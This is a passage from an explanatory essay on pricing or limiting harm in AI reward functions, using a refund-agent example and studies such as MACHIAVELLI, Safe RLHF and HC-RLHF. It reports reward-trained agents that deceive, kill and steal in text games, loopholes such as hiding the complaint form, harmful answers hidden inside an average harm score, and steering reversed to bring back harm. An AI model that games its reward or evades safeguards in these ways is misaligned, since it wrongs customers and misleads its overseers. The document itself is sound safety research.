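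Beale and colleagues write that a designer would ideally measure how ethical each strategy is and adjust the objective to match, which is the case for giving harm a price. For designers who can't do this, they suggest ranking a large sample of strategies by A and having people examine only the highest scorers, since checking the whole sample by hand may cost too much. Unethical strategies concentrate among the highest scorers, which are also the strategies the AI is most likely to adopt. The result also gives a rough estimate of η. If 35 of the top 100 strategies are unethical and Υ is about 10, then roughly 5% of all strategies are unethical. Beale and colleagues advise against relying heavily on the precision of such estimates.

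### What the principle assumes

The derivation treats the returns of different strategies as independent draws, but similar strategies usually have similar returns. Two pricing rules that differ by a penny will earn almost the same amount. Beale and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the answer then depends on how returns vary across the whole range of strategies and on where the unethical ones lie. Searching a million near-copies of a hundred pricing rules is probably little more likely to find an extreme return than searching the hundred rules themselves. Reinforcement learning also adjusts one policy step by step rather than sampling strategies at random, and it may never come near the most profitable abuse. The result is better evidence of which way optimisation pushes than of how far a given system will go.

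The definition of "unethical" is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to protect customers. A strategy counts as unethical when it carries a risk that people will punish the company for it. If a customer never learns that the shop owed her $40, and nobody else finds out, C is zero and the refusal counts as ethical. C measures the danger to the shop, so a shop that put only C into its reward function would be protecting itself from fines. Penalising H, the count of wrongful refusals, takes her loss into account whether or not anyone would have caught the shop.

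The same algebra works with harm to customers in place of C, provided that the system rates the harmful strategies above the harmless ones. Many harms fail this condition, so the principle doesn't cover them. For example, a rude reply that upsets a customer without closing the ticket any sooner earns no extra reward that would lead training to favour it.

It does not show that the remedy has to be a price on harm either. Beale and colleagues also suggest that learning systems may need to reject unethical outcomes explicitly, which is closer to a limit than a price.

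### A penalty in text games

The best-known benchmark for testing reward-seeking against labelled harms is MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023. It consists of 134 text-based games in which the player reads a scene and picks an action from a list. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes, with labels for actions that involve deception, killing, stealing and other wrongs. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, reports the original finding that agents trained by reinforcement learning with no ethical guardrails were the best at reaching their goals and had the highest rate of unethical behaviour.

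Pan and colleagues also trained an agent with what they called an artificial conscience. A language model predicts how immoral, power-seeking or damaging to other characters each available action is. If the prediction f passes a threshold γ (unrelated to the γ above), training subtracts a fixed amount from Q, the agent's estimate of the future reward from taking that action:

Q′ = Q − λ, if f > γ

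The penalty applies to the estimate of future reward rather than the reward itself, but it works as a price in much the same way.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of agent again on ten of the games. They also tried a method that needs no retraining. While an agent trained only for reward plays, the method blends the agent's action probabilities with those of classifiers that recognise particular kinds of harm. The harm scores below are scaled so that an agent picking actions at random scores 100.

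| Agent | Game points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking | Damage to others' well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on reward only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Trained with the harm penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Reward only, classifiers given half the weight | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 102 |
| Reward only, classifiers given all the weight | 11.9 | 95 | 88 | 96 |

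The reward-only agent committed 62% more violations than the random one. The harm penalty removed about nine-tenths of that excess and cost only 7% of the game points. This is strong support for pricing, at least in a setting where the harms have labels. Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that their own method avoids slightly more harm and lets a user change the balance without retraining. But giving the classifiers half the weight cost nearly half the points, so the penalty in training was a much cheaper way to get most of the improvement. (The comparison is inexact, because each of their steered agents targeted one kind of harm at a time and the totals are averages over those agents.)

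Random play is a low standard, since a random agent will still lie and kill when those actions are available. Even so, the penalised agent scored 121 for unfairness and 124 for non-physical harm, both well above the random agent's scores.

The relative sizes of the penalties for different harms also matter. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from killing and physical harm, deception and spying tended to rise. They suspect this is because the alternative to a violent wrong in the games is often a milder one. A designer who penalises killing but not lying may get more lies, which could be an acceptable trade-off or a sign that the set of penalties is incomplete.

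They also ran their method in reverse on the penalised agent. For some harms, including deception and killing, this brought violations close to those of the agent trained on reward alone. The penalty shapes what the agent learns, but it doesn't constrain someone who later gains control over how the agent picks its actions.

### A penalty in a simulated hospital

Other experiments show a less favourable trade. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, started from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method that limits how much each update can change a policy. Their version, Fair-PPO, subtracts a penalty for unequal treatment of two groups. In its simplest form the penalty is λ times:

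α · |G₁ − G₀| + β · |V₁ − V₀|

G₁ and G₀ are the average total rewards that the two groups received in the run just finished. V₁ and V₀ are estimates of the average rewards they will receive from the current situation onwards. La Malfa and colleagues added these estimates because collected rewards alone can be a poor guide early in training or when outcomes depend heavily on chance.

They tried it in a simulated hospital that receives 300 patients a day. Three AI agents choose a ward for each patient, assign escorts to those who need help moving, and transfer doctors between wards. Some patients have an impairment that slows them down, and the penalty applies to the gap in average reward between these patients and the rest. The last row of the table shows SOTO, an earlier method that combines a self-interested policy with one that maximises a measure of social welfare.

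| Training method | Patients treated per day | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

The setting that shrank the gap most reduced it by 22%, but the hospital treated 35% fewer patients. Another setting left the gap slightly larger than with no penalty. Part of the fall in patients may come from differences between training runs, because plain PPO treated only about 64 patients a day in a second comparison. Either way, the effect of each setting would be hard to predict from the weights alone.

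SOTO treated more than twice as many patients as any version of Fair-PPO, but its gap was larger. An impaired patient might well still prefer the SOTO hospital, so Fair-PPO's smaller gap may be another case of levelling down.

The same problem appeared in their other test, a game in which agents grow and eat berries and some agents can move only every second turn. The Fair-PPO policies with smaller gaps spent more time ripening bushes, which helps other agents, while those with larger gaps spent more time eating. But another existing method, FEN, had the smallest gap. Its agents ate berries until the supply ran out, so average rewards were very low. La Malfa and colleagues describe their results as a stimulus for discussion, not a basis for policy.

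### How large should the price be?

Knox and colleagues propose a way to find out what a penalty weight implies before training. The designer compares an option with a certain outcome, such as leaving a car parked, with a gamble that may end well or badly. The indifference point is the probability of success at which the reward function gives both choices the same score.

If a car's reward is +1 for each kilometre driven and −100 for each collision, a parked car scores 0. A car that crashes once every 100 kilometres also averages 0, because the 100 points it earns for distance cancel the penalty. For someone who commutes 20 kilometres a day, that is a crash every five days. A car that crashes less often than that scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

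Knox and colleagues applied this test to published driving rewards. They closely studied ten of the 19 papers in their review, and nine of those gave enough detail to calculate scores. Under seven of those nine rewards, a drive that ends in a crash halfway to its destination scores higher than leaving the car parked. None of the nine would require a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the most cautious reward, driving scores higher than parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for such drivers.

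That estimate is rough. Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes for drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37 to allow for alcohol. One of the nine rewards also came from a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. Neither point explains much of a factor of 2,000.

Knox and colleagues argue that the true weight of the crash penalty should reflect how much crashes matter, not how badly the car currently drives. Designers still have a reason to keep the penalty low at first, because a car that has barely learned to steer will crash often, and under a heavy penalty it may learn never to move. They can start training with a smaller weight and raise it to the true one as the car improves.

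Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found similar problems in a later set of driving papers. Most of the reward functions they reviewed add up terms for safety, progress and comfort without weighting them. Designers who do use weights have no clear guidelines for choosing them, and a weight that suits one situation or manoeuvre may not suit another. A hand-set collision penalty is also hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the size of every other term. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind an obstacle that loses a little reward for each moment it waits. If the car loses 0.1 points a second by waiting and 100 points by colliding, it loses fewer points by ramming the obstacle than by waiting longer than about 17 minutes.

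The simplest penalties are also the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Abouelazm and colleagues discuss one alternative, a penalty of x · (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed at impact and x is the base penalty. With v in metres per second, the penalty for a crash at 15 is about 50 times the penalty for a crash at 2. This puts the penalties for different crashes in better proportion, but somebody still has to choose x.

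### Eight checks on a reward function

Comparing indifference points is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues recommend. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the other four is a warning. The right-hand column shows each check applied to the refund agent.

| Check | What to look for | Example with refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of behaving instead of a result | A bonus for quoting the refund terms |
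| 2. Wrong ordering | A higher score for an outcome that people agree is worse | At λ = 1, ten wrongful refusals score higher than one |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | An indifference point that people would reject | A risky shortcut scores well despite a high chance of wronging the customer |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | Hiding the complaint form |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Results that matter but don't affect the score | Money paid to people who weren't entitled to it |
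| 6. Double counting | Two terms that measure the same result | Separate penalties for a wrongful refusal and for the complaint about it |
| 7. Trial and error | Changing the reward until the trained system performs well | Raising λ until one test run looks acceptable |
| 8. Incomplete description | Details of the task that the designer hasn't written down | Publishing λ but not the discount factor |

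Trial and error was the norm among the driving papers. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had trained a car, watched it drive, adjusted the weights or terms, and repeated the process until they were satisfied. A weight chosen this way may suit only the training method, test conditions and training time that the team used. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward. A λ that produced careful refunds in short trial runs might not do so after a much longer run.

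Knox and colleagues accept changing the reward after watching a system when the designer has learned something new from its behaviour about which outcomes matter, or when the designer is adjusting temporary training aids that are separate from the true reward.

These manual checks take judgement and a lot of work. Abouelazm and colleagues found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, and they consider it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a setting as complex as traffic. They suggest starting with software that generates dangerous traffic situations automatically. The indifference calculation can still be done by hand, since it needs only a few lines of arithmetic.

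### Pricing harm in money

Weights are hard to choose partly because the reward terms have different units, and no obvious rate converts minutes of delay into injuries. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without separate weights. For driving, the total would be the expected change in net profit for everyone affected, including people outside the car. Where an outcome has no market price, the designer would estimate what people are willing to pay to get or avoid it.

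Governments already put a price on the risk of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation set the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million. This figure applies to small changes in risk, so lowering one person's chance of dying by one in a million is worth $11.60. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1 and deaths are the only harm in the reward, driving scores higher than parking only when the car averages more than 11.6 million kilometres per death. The −100 per collision in the earlier example had no such source.

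The same method gives a λ for the refund agent. Suppose each resolved ticket saves the shop $2 of staff time and each wrongly refused customer loses $40. One wrongful refusal then loses as much as 20 resolved tickets save, so λ is 20. Policy A, with 90 resolved tickets and 10 wrongful refusals, scores 90 − 200, or −110. Policy B, with 80 resolved tickets and 1 wrongful refusal, scores 80 − 20, or 60. Any λ above 1.11 would have ranked B first, but the designer can explain where 20 came from, and a critic can object that $40 is too low because it ignores the hour the customer spent arguing.

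Finding the dollar figures can be as hard as finding the weights. Knox and colleagues tried to write a reward term for a car's progress and began by giving equal credit for each part of the route. Under that rule, a taxi service that always stops halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though the researchers would much prefer the second. The value of half a trip depends on where the passenger is going and why. For example, someone on the way to a chemist's may need urgent medicine or want a snack.

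Another drawback of willingness to pay is that it depends on how much money people have, so a designer who used each customer's own figure would penalise the AI less for harming poorer customers. Using a single figure for everyone avoids this but ignores differences in income.

### Who sets the price

In practice, the developer usually sets λ, the weight on the harm penalty. Knox and colleagues list many others with an interest in how a car drives, including passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, local residents and regulators, and they had found no research on how to measure whether a reward function reflects these people's interests. The conflict of interest is sharper for refunds, because a shop that sets its own λ decides how heavily its agent is penalised for wronging customers, and keeps the money when the agent refuses a refund.

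The law could set the price instead. Nerantzi and Sartor want legal penalties to enter an AI agent's calculations as costs, under a new system of sanctions separate from criminal law. They argue that existing civil and administrative penalties may not deter an agent, because the gain from breaking the law can be larger than the expected penalty. Suppose a shop keeps $40 each time it wrongfully refuses a customer, and a regulator detects one wrongful refusal in fifty and fines the shop $500 for it. The expected fine is only $10 per refusal, so refusing is still profitable. Unless the regulator caught more cases, the fine would have to be more than $2,000 to make refusing unprofitable. An agent that is penalised only when caught also has a reason to avoid detection. A charge for every wrongful refusal in the shop's records would not have to be raised to make up for missed cases, though a regulator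 would have to be able to trust the records.

Some people object to any price, whoever sets it, because it treats a wrong as something the system may commit if it earns enough reward elsewhere to offset the penalty. The shop owes the customer her $40 however many tickets are resolved quickly. Supporters reply that when a designer refuses to name a price, the reward function usually implies one anyway. The teams behind the nine driving rewards presumably never meant to approve of cars that crash so often, but the numbers they chose implied that such cars were acceptable. Writing the price down, in dollars if possible, lets other people see and dispute it.

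This is a good reply to designers who leave the harm out or pick a weight without examining it. It is weaker against someone who proposes a limit, because a limit is also a number that people can see and dispute. A limit can also reach some combinations of reward and harm that no fixed weight will produce. Most people would accept an exchange rate between reward and harm for fuel use or a few minutes of delay. An exchange rate is much harder to defend for refunds the shop already owes, unless the penalty is so large that the agent almost never withholds them.

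## The case for giving harm a limit instead of a price

People who reject any exchange rate between refunds owed and tickets resolved would set a limit on wrongful refusals and let the agent earn as much reward as it can within that limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue more generally in *Position* that a fixed weight is usually the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement, because it lets the system trade the requirement away.

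Their most basic objection concerns accountability. In the refund example, a developer who lowers λ from 1.2 to 1.1 crosses the break-even point, so policy A (10 wrongful refusals per hundred tickets) replaces policy B (1). In a log of training changes, this would look like routine tuning. If the shop had set a limit of five per hundred, the developer would have had to raise it to ten to allow policy A, and anyone reading the log would have seen that more wrongful refusals were now permitted. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a stated level is a claim about the system that is either true or false, so people can check it, report it and contest it.

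### The constrained problem

With a limit, the refund task becomes:

maximise E[O] subject to E[H] ≤ ε

O is the task outcome and H the harm measure, as before. E is the average over many runs, and ε is the limit on harm. A policy is feasible if it stays within the limit, and an infeasible policy can't be chosen, however high its O.

For systems that act over many steps, researchers use a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with a threshold. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total costs stay within every threshold.

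Each harm can therefore have a limit in its own units. The refund agent could have one limit on wrongful refusals and another on money paid to people who weren't entitled to it. The second limit would stop it from scoring well by paying every claim.

### Solutions that no fixed weight reaches

Suppose the agent could also learn a policy C, which resolves 84 tickets per hundred and wrongly refuses 5 customers. Under a limit of five, C is the best of the three policies, since A breaks the limit and B resolves only 80. No price makes C the best, because it scores higher than A only when λ is above 1.2 and higher than B only when λ is below 1.

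Ramirez and colleagues prove the same point with a small mathematical example adapted from Degrave and Korshunova. The task is to choose an x between 0 and π/2 that minimises cos x while keeping sin x at or below ε, a number between 0 and 1. Here cos x can be read as lost performance and sin x as harm. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x the limit allows, which is arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5 that is π/6, where cos x is about 0.87.

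With a fixed weight, the task is to minimise cos x + λ sin x. The graph of this function is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. Its value is 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2, which leaves three cases:

- If λ is below 1, the answer is π/2, where harm is as high as it can be.
- If λ is above 1, the answer is 0, where there is no harm and performance is at its worst.
- If λ is exactly 1, the two ends tie.

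No weight gives π/6, or arcsin ε for any other ε. Even the "correct" weight from constrained optimisation theory, ε/√(1 − ε²), leads to one of the two endpoints.

Each policy can be drawn as a point on a graph of reward against harm. In general, fixed weights can reach only the points that a string pulled tight around the whole set would touch. Policy C sits in a dent in the edge, just inside the straight line from A to B, so the string misses it. Convex problems have no such dents, so some weight always recovers the constrained solution. Deep learning problems are rarely convex, and a designer can't check for a dent near the limit without more or less solving the constrained problem first.

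Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most half of its connections. They searched for the right weight by repeatedly narrowing a range, and it took seven full runs to get within one percentage point of the target. A weight of 0.18 left 54% of the connections in use, 0.42 left 39%, and 0.22 finally left 50.5%. (The misses did little damage in this case, because training accuracy was close to 100% in every run.)

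### How a Lagrange multiplier moves

A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that the training process adjusts for itself. The designer supplies the limit, and after each round of training the weight changes by this rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(H − ε))

The step size, η, controls how fast the weight λ changes. When harm is above the limit, λ rises, and when harm is below it, λ falls, though never below zero. The system then trains on O − λ(H − ε), which for any given λ ranks policies the same way as O − λH, because λε is the same for every policy.

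The table applies the rule to the refund agent, with a limit of 5 and a step size of 0.1. The calculation assumes that the agent finds the highest-scoring of A, B and C in each round.

| Round | λ | Best policy | Wrongful refusals | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | A | 10 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | A | 10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | B | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | A | 10 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.6 | B | 1 | 1.2 |
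| 7 | 1.2 | B | 1 | 0.8 |

The weight never settles, but cycles between 0.8 and 1.6 every nine rounds, with A winning four rounds and B five. The average is exactly 5 wrongful refusals per hundred tickets, but no single round produces a policy with 5. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, make this complaint about multiplier methods in general. The guarantee covers only the average over training, and one cannot average a large model's parameters to get a policy that meets the limit.

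The cosine example has the same problem. For any λ, the graph of cos x + λ(sin x − ε) is a hill that peaks at arctan λ, and when λ has its correct value, the right answer is at the peak. Training moves x downhill in small steps, so it moves away from the right answer. If x drifts too high, sin x exceeds the limit and λ rises. The peak then moves past x, and x slides back towards 0. Once sin x is below the limit, λ falls and the process repeats. Ramirez and colleagues report that the plain rule either oscillates around the answer or gets stuck at one end of the range.

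They solve this by damping the updates with a PI controller, a standard tool in control engineering. The multiplier then responds to the latest change in the violation as well as to the accumulated total. The effect is equivalent to adding another term to the function that training minimises:

(ρ/2)(sin x − ε)²

This term is zero at the limit and grows on either side of it, so a large enough ρ turns the maximum there into a minimum. For ε = 0.5, any ρ above about 1.54 is enough. With damping, training reached arcsin ε for all eight limits tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

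Damping also works for the refund agent. If we subtract an extra 0.05(H − 5)² from the score, the weight λ rises from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1.0. At that point C scores highest, with 84 against 83.75 for A and 83.2 for B. C has exactly 5 wrongful refusals, which is the limit, so λ stops changing.

### A test with 20 weights and 20 step sizes

With a multiplier, the designer has to choose a step size instead of a weight. Ramirez and colleagues argue that the step size is much easier to choose, because a bad one leads to a poor solution to the right problem, while a bad weight means solving the wrong problem.

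They tested this on a simple classifier that sorts 400 points into two classes of equal size. They required its predicted probability of the first class to average at least 70%. Since only half the points belong to that class, meeting the requirement lowers accuracy. They used each of 20 values between 0 and 100 as a fixed weight in one run and as a step size in another.

Fifteen of the 20 step sizes brought the average to within one percentage point of the 70% target, but none of the 20 fixed weights did. A fixed weight of 1 gave an average of 54%, and the next weight up, 2.15, gave 75%. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

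Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a weight that works. The successful multipliers all ended at about 1.83, so that is an obvious value to try. The experiment is good evidence that multipliers are easier to tune, but it doesn't show that fixed weights must fail on this task. Part of the accuracy gap also arose because the fixed-weight classifier overshot the requirement. The multiplier added about 5% to the time for each run here and less than 2% in the handwriting task, which is a small increase if it saves even one extra run.

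### Limits in language-model training

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to chatbots. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Dai and colleagues collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness and trained a model on each. The model trained on harmfulness, called the cost model, gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

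"Safe RLHF" first applies the limit to every answer, allowing no cost score above zero. This is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning because it covers every answer the model might give to every prompt. The paper therefore requires only that the average cost score, plus a safety margin, stay at or below zero, and uses a multiplier to enforce this.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small and now outdated model, fell from 53% to 2.5%, as judged by paid annotators. Its answers also became more helpful. The multiplier can't be credited with all of the improvement, because the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. A more direct comparison replaced the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense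 of the other. The middle weights, 1 and 2, did better but still fell short of the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

More recent work has made the method require less computation. Safe RLHF needs three trained models: one for helpfulness, one for harm and the chatbot itself. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) needs only two because it uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. The first model learns from comparisons of helpfulness. The second learns from comparisons of harm, using the first to measure helpfulness, while a multiplier adjusts the balance between helpfulness and harm.

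In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot drafts several answers to each prompt, and their method, LARA, picks the one with the highest helpfulness score minus λ times its harm score. To set λ beforehand, LARA samples several answers to each of a small set of prompts and searches for the value at which average harm just meets the limit. The search is quick because average harm never rises as λ goes up. Chittepu and colleagues call λ a shadow price, the economics term for the value of loosening a limit slightly.

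LARA starts with a limit and ends with a fixed weight. Unlike in the cosine example, one fixed weight does produce the constrained optimum here, because the problem is convex in the relevant sense. LARA's theory considers every possible way of assigning probabilities to answers, and the objective includes a penalty for straying from the original chatbot. A real network can't represent every assignment of probabilities, so trained chatbots may fall short of this optimum. For language models, the argument that fixed weights miss the best solution therefore looks weaker than the arguments about tuning and accountability.

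### When good answers offset bad ones

A limit on average harm can hide serious harm in individual answers. Suppose a chatbot gives four answers with harm scores of −3, −3, −3 and +8. The average is −0.25, so the chatbot meets a limit of zero, though one answer in four is harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

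A model's average harm score can be within the limit even when some of its answers are unsafe. In one experiment, the small model Llama 3.2-3B was trained with Safe RLHF. Its average score was −6.92, comfortably within the limit, but only 77% of its answers were safe according to the same cost model.

A system that can choose at random may do best under an average limit by causing as much harm as possible some of the time. In the cosine example with ε = 0.5, a fair coin toss between x = 0 and x = π/2 gives an average sin x of 0.5, which meets the limit. The average cos x is also 0.5, much better than the 0.87 at π/6. Likewise, a refund agent that uses policy A for four-ninths of tickets and B for the rest resolves 84.4 per hundred, slightly more than C, with 5 wrongful refusals.

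To remedy this, Peng and colleagues penalise only the positive part of each score. The four answers above then count as 0, 0, 0 and 8, so the safe ones cannot offset the harmful one. The penalty weight rises while any harmful answers remain, up to a maximum, and never falls.

| Llama 3.2-3B | Average cost score | Safe answers, by the cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
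| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Peng and colleagues' method | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

The new method also made the model slightly more helpful, while Safe RLHF made it less helpful. GPT-4 judged a different selection of prompts, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable, but the ranking is the same in both. The new method still doesn't keep every answer within the limit, since 9% exceed it even by the cost model's own scores. Pandit and colleagues kept an average limit because a per-case limit depends on the single worst answer, which they expect would make training brittle.

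Good answers can offset bad ones only when the harm measure gives harmless answers negative scores. In a count of wrongful refusals, each ticket adds either 0 or 1, so treating one customer well can't cancel out wronging another. An average of zero would mean that the agent wrongly refused nobody. However, a limit of five wrongful refusals per hundred tickets would still allow all five to affect customers who write in Spanish. A separate limit for each group would prevent that. Ramirez and colleagues cite earlier work that set fairness limits across 100 subgroups.

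### Limits with a statistical test

A developer has to estimate average harm from a sample, so a system may seem to meet a limit through luck. In 2019 Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed Seldonian algorithms to control this risk. The user defines unsafe behaviour and chooses a small probability, δ. If g measures how far the system exceeds the limit, the algorithm must satisfy:

Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

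With δ at 0.1, the algorithm may return an unsafe system at most one time in ten. When there isn't enough confidence that a system is safe, it returns "No Solution Found". People then decide what to do, and might go back to the old system.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the idea to chatbots. Their method, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

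1. Set aside some of the prompts for a final test.
2. Train the chatbot on the rest with a multiplier and a stricter limit than the real one, so that it is likely to pass.
3. Score its answers to the held-out prompts and calculate an upper bound on average harm.
4. Return the chatbot only if that bound is within the real limit.

The upper bound in the third step comes from Student's t-test:

U = average + t · s/√m

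Here m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is a number that depends mainly on δ, about 1.28 when δ is 0.1. Suppose a chatbot's scores follow the earlier pattern of three −3s for every +8, with a limit of zero. The average is −0.25 and s is about 4.8. The chatbot fails with 400 test answers, where the bound is about +0.06, but passes with 1,000, where the bound falls to about −0.06.

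A quarter of the answers are harmful either way. The test protects against lucky samples, but good answers can still offset bad ones. The Seldonian framework lets the user choose what to measure, so a developer could avoid this by testing the share of harmful answers instead of the average score.

In 30 trials with δ at 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. That is only just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 10%. Every trained model passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues set five increasingly strict limits, from 0 down to −12, and ran each setting only once. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

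The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, so it is only as reliable as that model. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those used in testing. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, for instance if users learn to rephrase requests to evade the chatbot's safeguards.

### Objections to limits

Some harms have no natural threshold. Ramirez and colleagues accept this and recommend penalties for anything a designer merely wants to discourage. Refunds are an awkward case because the terms of sale imply a limit of zero, but an agent judging doubtful claims will sometimes get one wrong. Somebody has to choose a higher limit, such as five, and if the shop chooses it, it has the same conflict of interest as when it sets λ. Publishing the limit helps only if somebody outside the shop can check that the agent stays within it.

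Training with a multiplier can also be unreliable. Developers usually estimate harm from small batches of data, so λ follows a noisy signal, and damping adds settings to tune. Ramirez and colleagues admit that these methods don't yet work reliably without adjustment, but see this as a reason to improve them. They also mention that a multiplier that never stops rising often means the system can't meet the limit at all, which is useful to know before release.

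A system that meets its harm limit in training may still break it in use. Ramirez and colleagues reply that harm reduced by a penalty is no more likely to stay low on new data. That is fair, but people trust a stated limit more than a weight, so breaking it may do more damage. Testing on held-out data, as HC-RLHF does, deals with part of the problem.

The most interesting reply is that a fixed weight can enforce a limit if it applies only to the excess. Pandit and colleagues train on:

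O − λ · max(0, H − ε)

The penalty is λ for each unit of harm above the limit and zero below it. In the cosine example with ε = 0.5, any λ above about 1.73 now gives exactly π/6. For the refund agent with a limit of five, policy C scores highest at any λ above 1.2. In optimisation, this is called an exact penalty, because a large enough finite weight gives the same answer as enforcing the limit directly.

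Pandit and colleagues also prove a bound for cases where nobody knows how large the penalty weight λ needs to be. The highest-scoring policy can exceed the limit only if the extra reward at least equals the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the extra reward is at most R_max, so the excess is at most R_max/λ. The refund agent can resolve at most 100 tickets per hundred, so a λ of 200 limits the excess to half a wrongful refusal per hundred tickets. (Their theorem also allows rewards as low as −R_max, in which case this argument needs twice the weight for the same bound.) In practice, they used a more moderate weight. People preferred their chatbot's answers to those of rival systems in about 60% of comparisons, but the researchers had also changed the cost model, so the penalty may not be the reason.

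Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations from their criticism. They object to formulas that never state a limit, and a formula that penalises the excess has to state one. A designer could also use both kinds of penalty, with a small one for every wrongful refusal and a much larger one for each beyond the fifth. The agent would then still have a reason to reduce wrongful refusals from five to four.

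## The case for penalising only what a program can check

Prices and limits both require a value for H, and in the refund example somebody has to go through the tickets to work out what the shop owed each customer. A program can do part of this work. It can use the log to check whether the agent opened an account without verifying the caller's identity, or phoned a customer who had declined contact, but it usually can't assess whether the agent judged a disputed claim fairly.

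Bojie Li and Noah Shi built a training method called RLVP on this difference in July 2026. They argue that in an agent's working environment, it is easy to detect a bad move but hard to certify that a half-finished task is going well. They therefore recommend rewarding the finished task, subtracting points for forbidden acts that a program can identify, and being wary of rewarding intermediate steps. Their main example is an agent that makes phone calls for its user. It should call only during business hours, complete identity checks and stop calling people who don't answer. A reward for success doesn't enforce any of these rules, and breaking them often makes success more likely.

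Progress can be hard to score, as in software repair, where the obvious measure is the share of hidden tests that a repair passes. In two-thirds of the 48 repair tasks that Li and Shi examined, only one test was failing, so there was no partial progress to measure. On the rest, a 30-billion-parameter model scored zero in all 156 attempts. Progress is easier to score in mathematical proofs, because proof-checking software can count the steps left, and using that count in the reward sped up training.

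### Why equal scores teach nothing

RLVP uses group-relative training, a common way to train language-model agents. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Attempts that score above the average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the agent learns nothing from the group.

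When only success earns a reward, all the attempts in a group often earn the same reward, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from. An agent that succeeds one time in ten will fail all eight attempts in a group 43% of the time, and one that succeeds one time in fifty will do so 85% of the time. Li and Shi found that 65% of training updates on a chain of file operations were wasted in this way. Rewards can also stop differing because the agent has become good at the task. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which turned executable rules into exact rewards, outcome-only rewards levelled off within a few steps and left the agent little to learn from afterwards.

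A score for following the rules can supply the missing differences. If O is the outcome, Φ is the rule score and β is its weight, the variance of the reward within a group is:

Var(O + βΦ) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

Variance measures how much the values differ, and covariance measures whether success and rule-following tend to occur together. If every attempt fails, O is the same for all of them, so the first and last terms are zero. Only β²Var(Φ) remains, which is positive if some attempts follow the rules and others don't.

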